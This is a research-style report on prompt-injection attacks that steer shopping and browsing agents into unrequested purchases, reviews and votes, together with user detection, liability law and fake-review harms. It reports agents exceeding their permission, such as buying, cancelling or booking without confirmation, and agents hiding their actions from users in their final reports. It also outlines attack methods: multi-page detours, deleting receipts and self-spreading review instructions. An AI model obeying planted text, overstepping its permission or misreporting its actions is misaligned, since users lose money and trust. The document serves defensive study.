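StakeBench's scoring can also classify a hidden purchase as a disruption. In another template, the planted text contained an instruction to place three separate orders for a product when the user wanted one. If the agent did so, the run counted as compounded failure, though a user who received the product might not notice the other two orders until later. StakeBench measures what happened to the task, and it had no user participants, so it does not show what users would have noticed.

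#### Products that resemble the requested one

Wang and colleagues also varied how closely the attacker's product resembled the one the user wanted. When both belonged to the same category, the agent bought the attacker's product in 70.83% of runs on BrowserUse and 79.17% on NanoBrowser. When the attacker's product came from another category, the rates fell to 30.56% and 27.78%.

An unrequested purchase is also harder to notice when it resembles what the user wanted. If the user wanted a fax machine and the agent bought a different one, the cart contains one item of the right kind and the receipt comes from the expected shop. The user would spot a pair of sneakers immediately, but to notice the wrong fax machine, they have to remember the exact model or price.

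Wang and colleagues asked BrowserUse with GPT-5 to choose the best Diet Pepsi from packs of 8, 12 and 15. The agent chose the 15-pack in 10% of 30 runs, and in 76.67% after the researchers added false promotional badges to its picture. The order summary for a 15-pack might differ from that for a 12-pack only in quantity and price.

Users who leave the choice to the agent may have no particular product in mind. Leaving the choice to the agent also seems to help the attacker. In one purchase template, the attack succeeded in 77.78% of runs when the user said they were short of time and let the agent pay with the account's saved details. Without the permission to pay, the rate was 65.97%, and without the time pressure it was 61.11%. The attack still succeeded in most runs, so clearer limits on the agent's discretion would only partly protect users.

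#### Returning to the task after a detour

Some attacks include an instruction to return to the user's task. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that plants text on three pages along the agent's route. The first text suggests a detour that seems to help with the user's task. The second presents the attacker's goal as a step the agent must complete before continuing. The third instructs the agent to carry out that goal and then resume the original task.

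The user's task was to find a piece of information on a website, and the longest tasks needed ten steps to reach the right page. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model from 2025. On the longest tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 47.62% of runs under WebTrap, compared with 17.46% under the best of six earlier attacks. In another 9.52% of WebTrap runs, the agent completed only the attacker's goal, so it also finished the user's task in about five out of six successful attacks.

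The attack was easier to notice on tasks that needed eight steps. The agent completed both the user's goal and the attacker's in 23.81% of runs and only the attacker's in 26.19%, so slightly more than half of the successful attacks left the user without an answer.

Agents also seem to return readily from short detours. In a pilot test with 20 runs per setting, Liu and colleagues planted a single instruction to visit one page and come back, and the agent did so in more than half of the runs. Opening a cart link and going back to the reviews would be a similar detour. However, the attacker's goals were actions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, not purchases, and the controls were simplified so that an agent that was poor at using websites could still complete them.

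Liu and colleagues assume that the user doesn't watch the agent and sees only whether the task is complete. This is plausible for an agent that works in the background, but shops also send receipts, which an attacker would have to deal with to hide an order.

### The agent's final report

Many users will see only the agent's final message, which would reveal an unrequested action if it listed every change the agent had made. But an agent that answers only the question may leave the action out, and one that mistook the action for part of the task may present it as useful work. Hossen's agents, for example, reported the access approval as progress, so the user learned of the approval but got no warning that anything was wrong.

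People rarely become suspicious of a compromised agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to work with agents the researchers had compromised. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, replying to email or planning a trip. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

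Only 8.6% of participants who saw a single disclaimer at the start answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder with every response and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious. Across the whole study, 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate.

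Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, but their checks may have been too narrow to help. One participant looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI with the logic. Another missed the warnings while concentrating on the task. Technical experts did no better than other participants and noticed less in the two coding tasks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed a defect that caused no visible failure. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A shopper would make a similar mistake by checking that the requested product had been ordered but not checking for a second order.

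None of these studies measured how often people discover an unrequested purchase or review after an agent has made it. Yan's participants decided on purchases and a post that a prompt had already described, and Tang and colleagues tested an extra cart item mainly on people shopping for themselves. Li and colleagues' nine tasks included an agent that made a competitor's travel prices look higher, but none that placed an unrequested order. The 8.6% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that users would notice, but it can't be used to estimate how many would.

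### Carts, receipts, statements and review pages

Shops, forums and banks keep their own records, which can reveal an action even if the agent's report omits it. But the user has to look at the right record and recognise what is wrong.

| Record | What would reveal the action | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Cart count | A higher number beside the cart icon | Other items in the cart, or a swap that leaves the number unchanged |
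| Email receipt | The product, price and delivery address | A crowded inbox, or a receipt the user was expecting anyway |
| Card statement | An unexpected amount or an extra charge | A familiar shop name and no list of products |
| Public review page | A review under the user's name | The user has no reason to visit the page |

The fax machine example is one of the easier cases to detect. The user asked only for a summary, so any receipt for a fax machine is out of place. If the user had asked the agent to buy a fax machine, they would expect a receipt and might not notice an unwanted warranty listed on it.

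An agent with access to the user's email could also delete the receipt. One attack in Li and colleagues' study made an email agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. To place an order and delete the receipt, an agent would need access to both the shop and email accounts, which some users will give a personal agent. The order would still appear in the shop's order history and on the card statement.

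When an agent adds an item to the cart, the shop usually sends no receipt until someone places an order. The user may not visit the shop again for weeks, and by then may think they added the item themselves. If they check out quickly with saved details, they may first see it on the receipt.

Reviews and posts are public, but other people will probably see them before the user does. Most customers don't reread the reviews of a product after buying it, and a shop that moderates reviews may publish one days after the agent wrote it. On a forum, the user may first learn of a post from a notification that someone has replied. The user is even less likely to notice a vote, since many sites show only the total.

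Card statements usually give only the seller's name, the date and the amount of each charge, so a second charge from a shop the user often buys from could easily be mistaken for an order the user placed. A free trial might not appear until the first payment is due, perhaps a month after the agent started it. By then, the user is unlikely to connect the charge with a request to summarise some reviews.

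## Unwanted purchases and who bears the loss

A user who discovers an unwanted order can often cancel or return it, but someone may still lose money. The loss may fall on the user, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's provider, depending on how far the order has progressed, what these companies have promised, and laws that mostly predate web agents.

### Reported cases

The clearest case comes from The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), in which columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and those accounts had saved cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs there to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He had left the computer when a credit card app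 alerted him to a purchase.

The order cost $31.43. The eggs were $13.19, and the rest was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the purchase only after making it. It gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required the user's confirmation before any purchase.

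The cases from autumn 2026 rest on weaker evidence, mostly users' own posts. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes three involving Instinct, an assistant that people text through iMessage or WhatsApp and can connect to a credit card. One user asked it to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 charge for a restaurant reservation he hadn't authorised. The article calls this a cancellation fee in the text and a no-show fee in the headline. Resy, a restaurant booking service, temporarily suspended a third user's account after Instinct made a large number of reservation attempts.

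In another case, Matt Robb of Toronto used Meta's Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported that a standing message setting had let Muse reply to buyers. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before agreeing to a visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

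These accounts describe an agent that went further than the user wanted, sometimes under a permission that was broader than the user realised. None of them attributes this to planted text. The evidence for attacks comes from researchers' own tests, such as StakeBench and Zenity's demonstrations. Attacks on real shoppers could be going unnoticed, since a victim would see only an order and might call it a mistake. A handful of press reports also can't show how often agents make unwanted purchases, because most people don't publish an account of an unexpected $31 charge.

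### From a filled cart to a charged order

An unwanted item costs the buyer more the longer it goes unnoticed, and the seller's costs rise too.

| Stage | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Item in the cart | None yet | Reserved stock at some shops, and a false sign of demand |
| Order placed but not sent | Time to cancel, and money tied up until the refund | Staff time and sometimes a card-processing fee |
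| Order delivered | Return postage, any delivery charge the shop keeps, and time | The refund, the original delivery, and goods that may have lost value |
| Charge disputed | Time, and a wait for the bank's decision | A dispute fee, and possibly both the goods and the money |
| Subscription started | Every payment until the user cancels | Refunds and disputes over several payments |

Fees can exceed the price of the goods, as they did in the egg order. They are also harder to recover, because the courier has already done the work once the eggs are delivered. With a subscription, the loss depends mostly on how long the user takes to notice it. A $15 monthly plan noticed after four payments has cost $60, even though no single charge looks alarming.

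A filled cart usually causes a seller little loss, but some shops reserve items while they are in a cart. The RealReal, a shop for second-hand luxury goods, reserves an item for 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) describes a test by Mia Sato of The Verge, who asked Muse to put 10 new listings in a cart and repeated the request each time the reservation expired. Other shoppers couldn't buy the items for hours. Sato asked for these holds, but an agent that opened cart links unasked could hold stock in the same way. Unwanted cart additions would also make a shop overestimate demand if it used them to rank products or decide what to reorder.

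Yildirim (2026) reports in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* that The RealReal responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out. Such defences may also turn away real customers who shop through agents.

### US limits on liability for card payments

US law gives consumers strong protection against unauthorised payments, so who bears the loss from an agent's unwanted purchase depends largely on whether the purchase counts as unauthorised. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies generally remove even that liability, but they too apply only to unauthorised charges.

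Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. If someone loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out, they are liable for at most $50. After that, they can be liable for up to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, they can be liable for the full amount of later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

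Both rules define an unauthorised payment as one made by someone other than the customer. Under Regulation Z, that person must have no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, and the cardholder must receive no benefit from the use. Regulation E has a similar definition but requires only that the person lack actual authority. It also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

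The official commentary on each rule says that a cardholder who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is liable for payments that exceed the authority given. On this reading, Fowler was liable for the $31.43 because he gave Operator access to accounts with saved cards, even though Operator went beyond its instructions. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, reports that banks take this view. Its only expert is Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, and it cites no statute or ruling.

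The comparison with a family member is imperfect because software isn't a person, but that doesn't clearly help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user may be the one who made the payment through it, and a payment by the cardholder isn't unauthorised.

Users have a better argument when an attacker caused the purchase. Under the commentary on Regulation Z, a transaction is unauthorised if someone obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction", through fraud or robbery. An attacker who plants text that makes an agent place an order has arguably initiated the transaction through fraud. The equivalent comment on Regulation E mentions only someone who obtained the means of access through fraud, and an attacker who never sees the card or password hasn't done that. A bank could also compare the agent to a customer whom a fraudster tricks into paying, and banks generally treat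 those payments as authorised.

The cardholder must also have received no benefit. An order sent to a stranger's address gives the user no benefit, but the eggs arrived at Fowler's door. A user who keeps the goods has a much weaker claim than one who refuses the parcel.

A credit card user may also be able to dispute the charge as a billing error, which Regulation Z defines to include a charge for goods that the consumer didn't accept. The user must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. State law determines whether the user accepted the goods. A user can at least argue that they didn't accept a fax machine if they send it back unopened, but probably not after plugging it in.

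### Automated orders under US contract law

Even if a payment dispute reverses the charge, the shop may still hold the user to the order, so contract law also matters. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, allows software to form a contract even when nobody reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind.

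The uniform act's official comments treat such software as a tool and generally hold its user responsible for the results. *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, takes a similar position. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, in which one person acts on another's behalf, so the question of whether it exceeded its authority doesn't arise in the usual way. Direct Message News concludes that no settled legal framework exists for these errors. That is a fair description of how courts would treat an agent that ignored its instructions, but the starting presumption clearly favours the shop.

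The uniform act also lets someone cancel the result of an error they made while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, return what they received or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from what they received. The parties can't waive this rule by agreement.

It is unclear whether the rule covers an error by the user's own software. It refers to an error "made by the individual", and in the egg case Operator made the error. But if Operator is only Fowler's tool, its wrong click could count as his, as a slip of the mouse would. This may seldom matter, because an ordinary checkout shows the order before the customer submits it, which gives an opportunity to correct the error even if only the agent saw the page. The rule is more likely to apply when a shop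 places the order as soon as someone clicks a button on the product page.

Under general contract law, a buyer who made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract can sometimes escape it if the shop was at fault for the mistake or had reason to know of it. This argument is stronger against a shop that slipped a warranty into the cart than against one that received an ordinary-looking order. For subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires the seller to obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging. It is also unclear whether an agent's click on a free-trial button gives that consent.

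### EU and UK rules

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the payer. If a card is lost, stolen or misused, the payer bears at most €50 of the loss, but can bear all of it if they were grossly negligent.

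As in the United States, a bank can argue that the user agreed to the payment by saving a card and letting an agent use the account. The user can answer that letting an agent compare prices isn't consent to a particular payment. The bank has to prove that the user agreed, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough.

The bank's security check may settle whether the payment was authorised. For online payments, EU law normally requires strong customer authentication, such as approval in a banking app that shows the amount and the payee. A user who approved the egg purchase this way would find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised. If the bank skipped the check and the payment was unauthorised, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

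The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 work similarly, with a £35 limit. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects the cardholder when another person uses the account, unless that person was acting as the cardholder's agent or the law treats them as one. Parliament wrote this rule with human agents in mind, and the same doubt remains about whether software can be "another person".

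#### The right to withdraw

Consumers in the EU and UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods without giving a reason, so they often don't need to establish whether an attacker, a badly designed page or the agent's own error caused the order. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer usually pays the return postage and doesn't get back any extra charge for faster delivery. Since June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

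The right would clearly cover an unwanted fax machine, but it would have been little help with most of the purchases and bookings that users have reported. It excludes restaurant and hotel bookings for a set date, as well as goods that spoil quickly, which probably include eggs. It generally doesn't apply to airline tickets either.

In both the EU and the UK, a seller needs the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. If the seller instead relied on a preselected option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer can reclaim the extra payment. A user whose agent left a preselected warranty in the cart could therefore still get a refund for it.

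US law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase, so they depend mainly on the shop's policy. Flights to, from or within the US are a partial exception. Airlines must let customers who book at least a week before departure either cancel within 24 hours without penalty or hold the fare for that long without paying. This rule could help someone whose agent booked the wrong flight, but not the Instinct user whose agent cancelled a correct booking.

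### What agent providers, shops and card companies promise

Agent providers mainly promise to ask before buying. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. According to AARP, the US organisation for older people, OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before actions such as purchases.

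These promises are meant to prevent unwanted purchases and don't commit either company to pay for one. Operator was also supposed to ask before buying. In response to the egg order, OpenAI promised stricter confirmations and better detection of ambiguous requests, but the statement quoted by The Washington Post didn't mention compensation. A UK user may have a claim against the provider under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill. Even to recover $31, the user would have to do a lot of work to show that the agent is a service covered by the Act and that the provider didn't meet that standard.

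Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, and Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a payments consultancy, lists "Amex-backed protection" among the benefits of handing purchases to an agent. The value of this protection depends on which agents and payments qualify. If an agent clicks through an ordinary checkout with a saved card, the card company may be unable to tell that software placed the order.

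Several companies have responded by trying to keep agents out. In September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse and said it had received no advance notice that Muse would access its shop (James, 2026, *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience*). *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report in The Verge that Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block them from customer accounts.

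| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse) | Separate approval for each purchase | Who pays if the agent doesn't ask, or the user approves by mistake |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT's agent mode) | Permission before a purchase | The same |
| American Express | Protection against incorrect AI purchases | Which agents and payments qualify |
| Visa and Mastercard | No liability for unauthorised charges | Whether an agent's mistake is unauthorised |
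| United and Delta | No bookings by agents | What happens to a booking that gets through |
| The RealReal | Stronger technical barriers to agents | Refunds for orders that get past them |

A shop's ban on agents can prevent some unwanted orders, but it could leave a user worse off if their agent gets through. Breaking the shop's terms doesn't in itself make the payment unauthorised, and it gives the shop less reason to offer a goodwill refund. A bank's block keeps the agent out of the user's bank account but doesn't stop it from paying with that bank's card at a shop that has the details on file.

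### A worked estimate of losses from attacks

Nobody has published enough data to calculate how much users lose to attacks on shopping agents, but a simple model can show which missing figure matters most. Let N be the number of shopping tasks, e the share in which the agent meets an attack designed to make it buy something, and s the share of those attacks that end in a charged order. Let V be the average cost of an order, including delivery, and r the share of that cost the user gets back. The expected loss to users is

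L = N × e × s × V × (1 − r).

Suppose agents run a million shopping tasks, one in 1,000 encounters an attack, and 5% of those attacks lead to an unwanted order. Suppose also that each order costs $60 and users recover 70% of the money. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Under them, 1,000 tasks would encounter an attack and 50 would end in unwanted orders. The charges would total $3,000, of which users would lose $900.

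Doubling N, e, s or V would double the loss, so all four matter equally in the formula, but some are more uncertain than others. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Loss to users | Highest loss divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.1% | 0.001% to 1% | $9 to $9,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 0.2% to 50% | $36 to $9,000 | 250 |
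| Cost of an order | $60 | $15 to $300 | $225 to $4,500 | 20 |
| Share recovered | 70% | 95% to 10% | $150 to $2,700 | 18 |

The share of tasks exposed adds the most uncertainty to the result, because there is no published figure to limit its range. The range for the success rate has some basis in the AgentDojo and StakeBench experiments, although neither measured charged orders on a real shop. The number of tasks affects the total just as much, but an agent's provider can count them.

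The assumptions also affect one another. If attacks succeed more often or users recover less, attackers have more to gain, and exposure will probably rise. Exposure could also jump, because one planted review on a popular product might reach thousands of agents in a day.

The $900 leaves out costs that don't appear on a card statement. If 40 of the 50 users each spend an hour getting their money back, and an hour is worth $20, that adds $800. Shops at first bear most of the $2,100 that users recover, though they can make up part of the loss by reselling the goods.

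Accidental purchases could easily cost users more than attacks. With the starting values, an attack causes an unwanted order in one task out of 20,000. If agents also bought something by accident in one task out of 10,000, they would place another 100 unwanted orders and cost users an extra $1,800, twice as much as the attacks. An accident rate that low would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment with a few hundred runs.

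## Fake reviews and forum posts from real accounts

An unwanted review mostly harms the shoppers who rely on it and the sellers whose ratings it changes, while an unwanted order mainly costs the account's owner money. The owner may lose nothing at first from such a review and so has little reason to look for one.

Planted text can control what an agent posts. One of Wu and colleagues' attacks aimed to make the agent post a positive comment when the user had asked for a negative one. In one StakeBench template, the user asks the agent to review a product, and the planted text leads it to post a low rating with false claims about a hazard. Attacks on sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, depending on the agent, though Wang and colleagues found that those aimed at ratings succeeded less than half the time.

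An agent can also misreport the review to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in simulated tasks. In one scenario, the user wanted a five-star review, and the attacker had to make the agent post one star and tell the user it had posted five. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message also hid what it had done.

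Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message also appeared innocent. These percentages include every failed draft of an attack, but the attackers could also see the whole conversation in advance, which a real attacker can't. The percentages don't measure how often an agent would post a false review.

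In the StakeBench template and the competition scenario, the user wanted a review and the attacker changed its content. Neither tests whether an agent would post a review when the user asked only for a summary.

### What a review platform would see

When an attacker uses planted text to make an agent post a review, the review comes from the account of a real customer who doesn't know about it. Fake accounts have no real customer behind them, while paid reviewers are real customers who know their reviews are dishonest.

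Some fake reviews already come from accounts with a real history and carry a "verified purchase" label, which a shop gives to reviews from accounts that bought the product there. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who recruit reviewers through platforms such as Facebook and offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. If a recruit buys the product and gets a refund later, the review has the same label as any other customer's.

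An agent can now post a fake review from a real account without the owner knowing. Paid reviewers exchange messages with a recruiter and receive money, which investigators can trace, and investigators can also join the recruitment group and watch. An owner whose agent posted the review has no such messages or payment to trace.

| Signal | Fake account | Paid reviewer | Steered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
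| Account history | Short or invented | Real | Real |
| Verified purchase | Often missing | Common | Only if the owner bought the product |
| Shared reviewers | One operator's accounts review the same products | Recruits review many products that buy reviews | Probably little overlap |
| Timing | Often in bursts | Sometimes in bursts, or soon after purchase | Follows agents' visits to the page |
| Wording | Often repetitive | Varied | Repetitive if the attacker dictates it |

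The last column is inference, because platforms keep most of their detection methods secret and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a real platform's filters catch reviews posted by agents.

Such reviews seem most likely to defeat detection methods that look for shared reviewers. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, found that Amazon products with bought reviews cluster because their sellers recruit from the same pool of people. Reviews prompted by planted text come from the accounts of whichever agents happen to read it, so those accounts may have nothing else in common.

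Other signals would still work. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission list three warning signs for businesses that pay for reviews: reviews that appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, an unusual number in a short period, and references to the wrong product. Text planted on a popular page could easily cause a burst of reviews. An agent that reads reviews is also usually working for someone who hasn't bought the product yet, so its review would lack the verified label, and some shops would reject it. Agents that run in remote browsers may be detectable because they connect from a data centre.

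A requested review with altered content is much harder to catch than an unrequested one. If someone who bought a fax machine a month ago asks an agent to review it, the account, purchase and timing are all genuine, and only the rating or text is false. But the attacker gets at most one such review from each customer who asks an agent to write one, and has to place instructions where that customer's agent will read them.

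No confirmed case of a steered agent posting a fake review on a real platform appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the account's owner may never see the review, and a platform that removes it may never learn that an agent posted it. Recent fake-review cases have involved AI in a different role. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition authority alleged that one provider served about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and reviewers paid through Telegram.

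### What fake reviews do to buyers and sellers

The evidence on harm comes from fakes that people wrote, bought or designed for an experiment. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, recruited 10,000 people in the UK to shop on a site that resembled Amazon. Each chose among five equally priced products: one better than average, one worse and three in between. Some groups saw fake positive reviews of the worst product, and a control group saw none.

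The fake reviews made people more likely to choose a lower-quality product. The researchers estimate the loss at about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Some participants first received advice on fake reviews, which reduced the loss by 44%. People who already distrusted reviews were less affected.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had requested reviews in private Facebook groups. Ratings and review counts rose while sellers were buying reviews, but only for a short time. To separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising or discounts, the researchers used a temporary change in how Amazon policed reviews. They found that manipulation had a large effect on sales.

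Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, so the sellers had already benefited. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that buyers found out after paying.

Businesses can also use fake reviews to harm competitors. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked could. Hotels near a small independent competitor had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Expedia's booking requirement seems to have deterred such attacks by making each fake review expensive. An attacker who altered real guests' reviews would not have to pay for bookings.

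Most of this should also apply to reviews posted by agents, because shoppers see the same stars and text whoever posted them. But an attacker who uses agents can spend much less. As an illustration, a seller who refunds a $25 product for each review pays $2,500 for 100 reviews. If, in an equally hypothetical case, 10,000 logged-in agents read planted text and 1% post what the attacker wants, the attacker gets 100 reviews for almost nothing. The attacker has less control than the seller over the number and timing of reviews, though, because the attacker has to wait for agents to arrive.

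The experiments measured human readers, but a growing share of readers are agents, so the 12-cent estimate may be too high or too low for purchases that agents make. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao et al., 2024) proposed that malicious sellers could flood a shop with fake praise to mislead a shopping agent, but didn't test this.

### Votes, comments and forum posts

Manipulating a forum can take far fewer accounts than manipulating a product's rating. A popular product may have thousands of ratings, so one more barely moves the average. But a new forum comment starts with no votes, and the first vote may determine how many people see it.

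In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how one early vote affects later votes. They randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote and raised the final score by 25% on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. A steered agent that upvotes a post could have the same effect as the artificial upvotes.

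Comments that agents post from real accounts can create a false consensus, the impression that many independent people agree. Fake accounts can do this too, but a suspicious reader may find little in their profiles, while a real member's profile would show years of ordinary activity. No experiment seems to have measured how much more persuasive that makes the comment.

The closest real case involved fake accounts, not members' agents that someone had taken over. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers disclosed that they had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit debate forum, from accounts posing as ordinary people. The moderators learned of the comments from the researchers. The case shows that AI-written comments can go unrecognised on a busy forum for months.

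A forum post can also harm the account's owner directly. Other members will assume the owner wrote it, and so may an employer or client if the account uses the owner's real name. A product review usually attracts less attention, but a small business could complain about one that falsely accuses it of selling dangerous goods.

The site may also suspend the account. Forums commonly ban vote manipulation and spam, and their logs would record only that the requests came from the owner's session. A suspended member can lose years of posts and contacts, and on a shop the suspension may also affect orders and refunds. Resy suspended the Instinct user after the agent misbehaved, though that case involved reservations. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons for a suspension and to allow the user at least six months to contest it for free.

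### Reviews that carry instructions to other agents

A review posted by a steered agent can contain a planted instruction. The first agent reads the attacker's review and posts another that includes the same instruction. A second agent, working for a different user, reads the new review and does the same. The attacker writes only the first review, and the later ones come from real customers' accounts.

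Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed this kind of spread in email in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They built a test system of AI email assistants and sent one a message that led it to copy the message into its replies, which then affected the assistants that received them. On shops and forums, StakeBench and a study by Wu and colleagues tested only whether an agent will post what an attacker wants. They didn't test whether the new post affected a second agent, and spread through reviews or forum posts still seems to be only a proposal.

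Whether such a text would keep spreading depends on the average number of new copies that each copy produces:

R = n × s.

Here n is the number of additional logged-in agents that read a copy before a moderator removes it, and s is the share of them that post another working copy. The number of copies tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. For the number to grow, each copy would have to reach more than 200 agents if s were 0.5%, but 12 would be enough if s were 8.5%. These are the lowest and highest success rates from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. They are used here only for scale, because attackers in that competition didn't have to make an agent reproduce their text.

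On a shopping site, n is probably small. An agent that summarises a fax machine's reviews would most naturally post its copy on the same page, where later agents would have read the original anyway. The copy would reach new readers only on another product's page, and the shop may accept reviews there only from buyers. Copies can spread more easily on a forum because members routinely post in many threads. Fast moderation reduces n on both kinds of site.

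One planted review on a popular product can already reach many agents, so copying it would mainly make the attack harder to remove. Moderators who deleted the first review would still have to find the copies.

### Rules on fake reviews

US, UK and EU laws ban fake reviews, but they mainly regulate businesses. The US rule took full effect on 21 October 2024. Under the text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a business must not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. A business that buys such reviews of its own products breaks the rule if it knew or should have known they were false. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

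| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business behind the fake review | Banned from creating, selling or knowingly buying it | Banned from submitting or commissioning it | Banned from submitting or commissioning it to promote products |
| Site that hosts reviews | Exempt under the rule if it only hosts them | Must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must disclose whether and how it checks that reviews come from real customers |
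| Ordinary account owner | Not liable under the rule for what a review says | Outside the ban, which covers traders | Outside the ban, which covers traders |

The US rule probably covers a business that plants text to make other people's agents post false reviews, because the business has arguably "created" the reviews by causing the agents to write them. No court seems to have decided this. The ban on paying for positive or negative reviews wouldn't apply, because nobody pays the account's owner.

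Another part of the rule covers fake indicators of social media influence, such as likes and comments from bots or "hijacked accounts". The definition also includes indicators that don't reflect a real person's activities or opinions, which fits an upvote from a steered agent, even though "hijacked accounts" most naturally describes accounts whose passwords someone has stolen. The ban applies to anyone who sells, distributes or buys indicators that they knew or should have known were fake. It applies only where the indicators can misrepresent influence for a commercial purpose, so it wouldn't cover rigging votes in a political argument.

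#### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC enforced the rule lightly at first. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency had alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, when it sent ten warning letters in December 2025. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two larger cases that followed in spring 2026.

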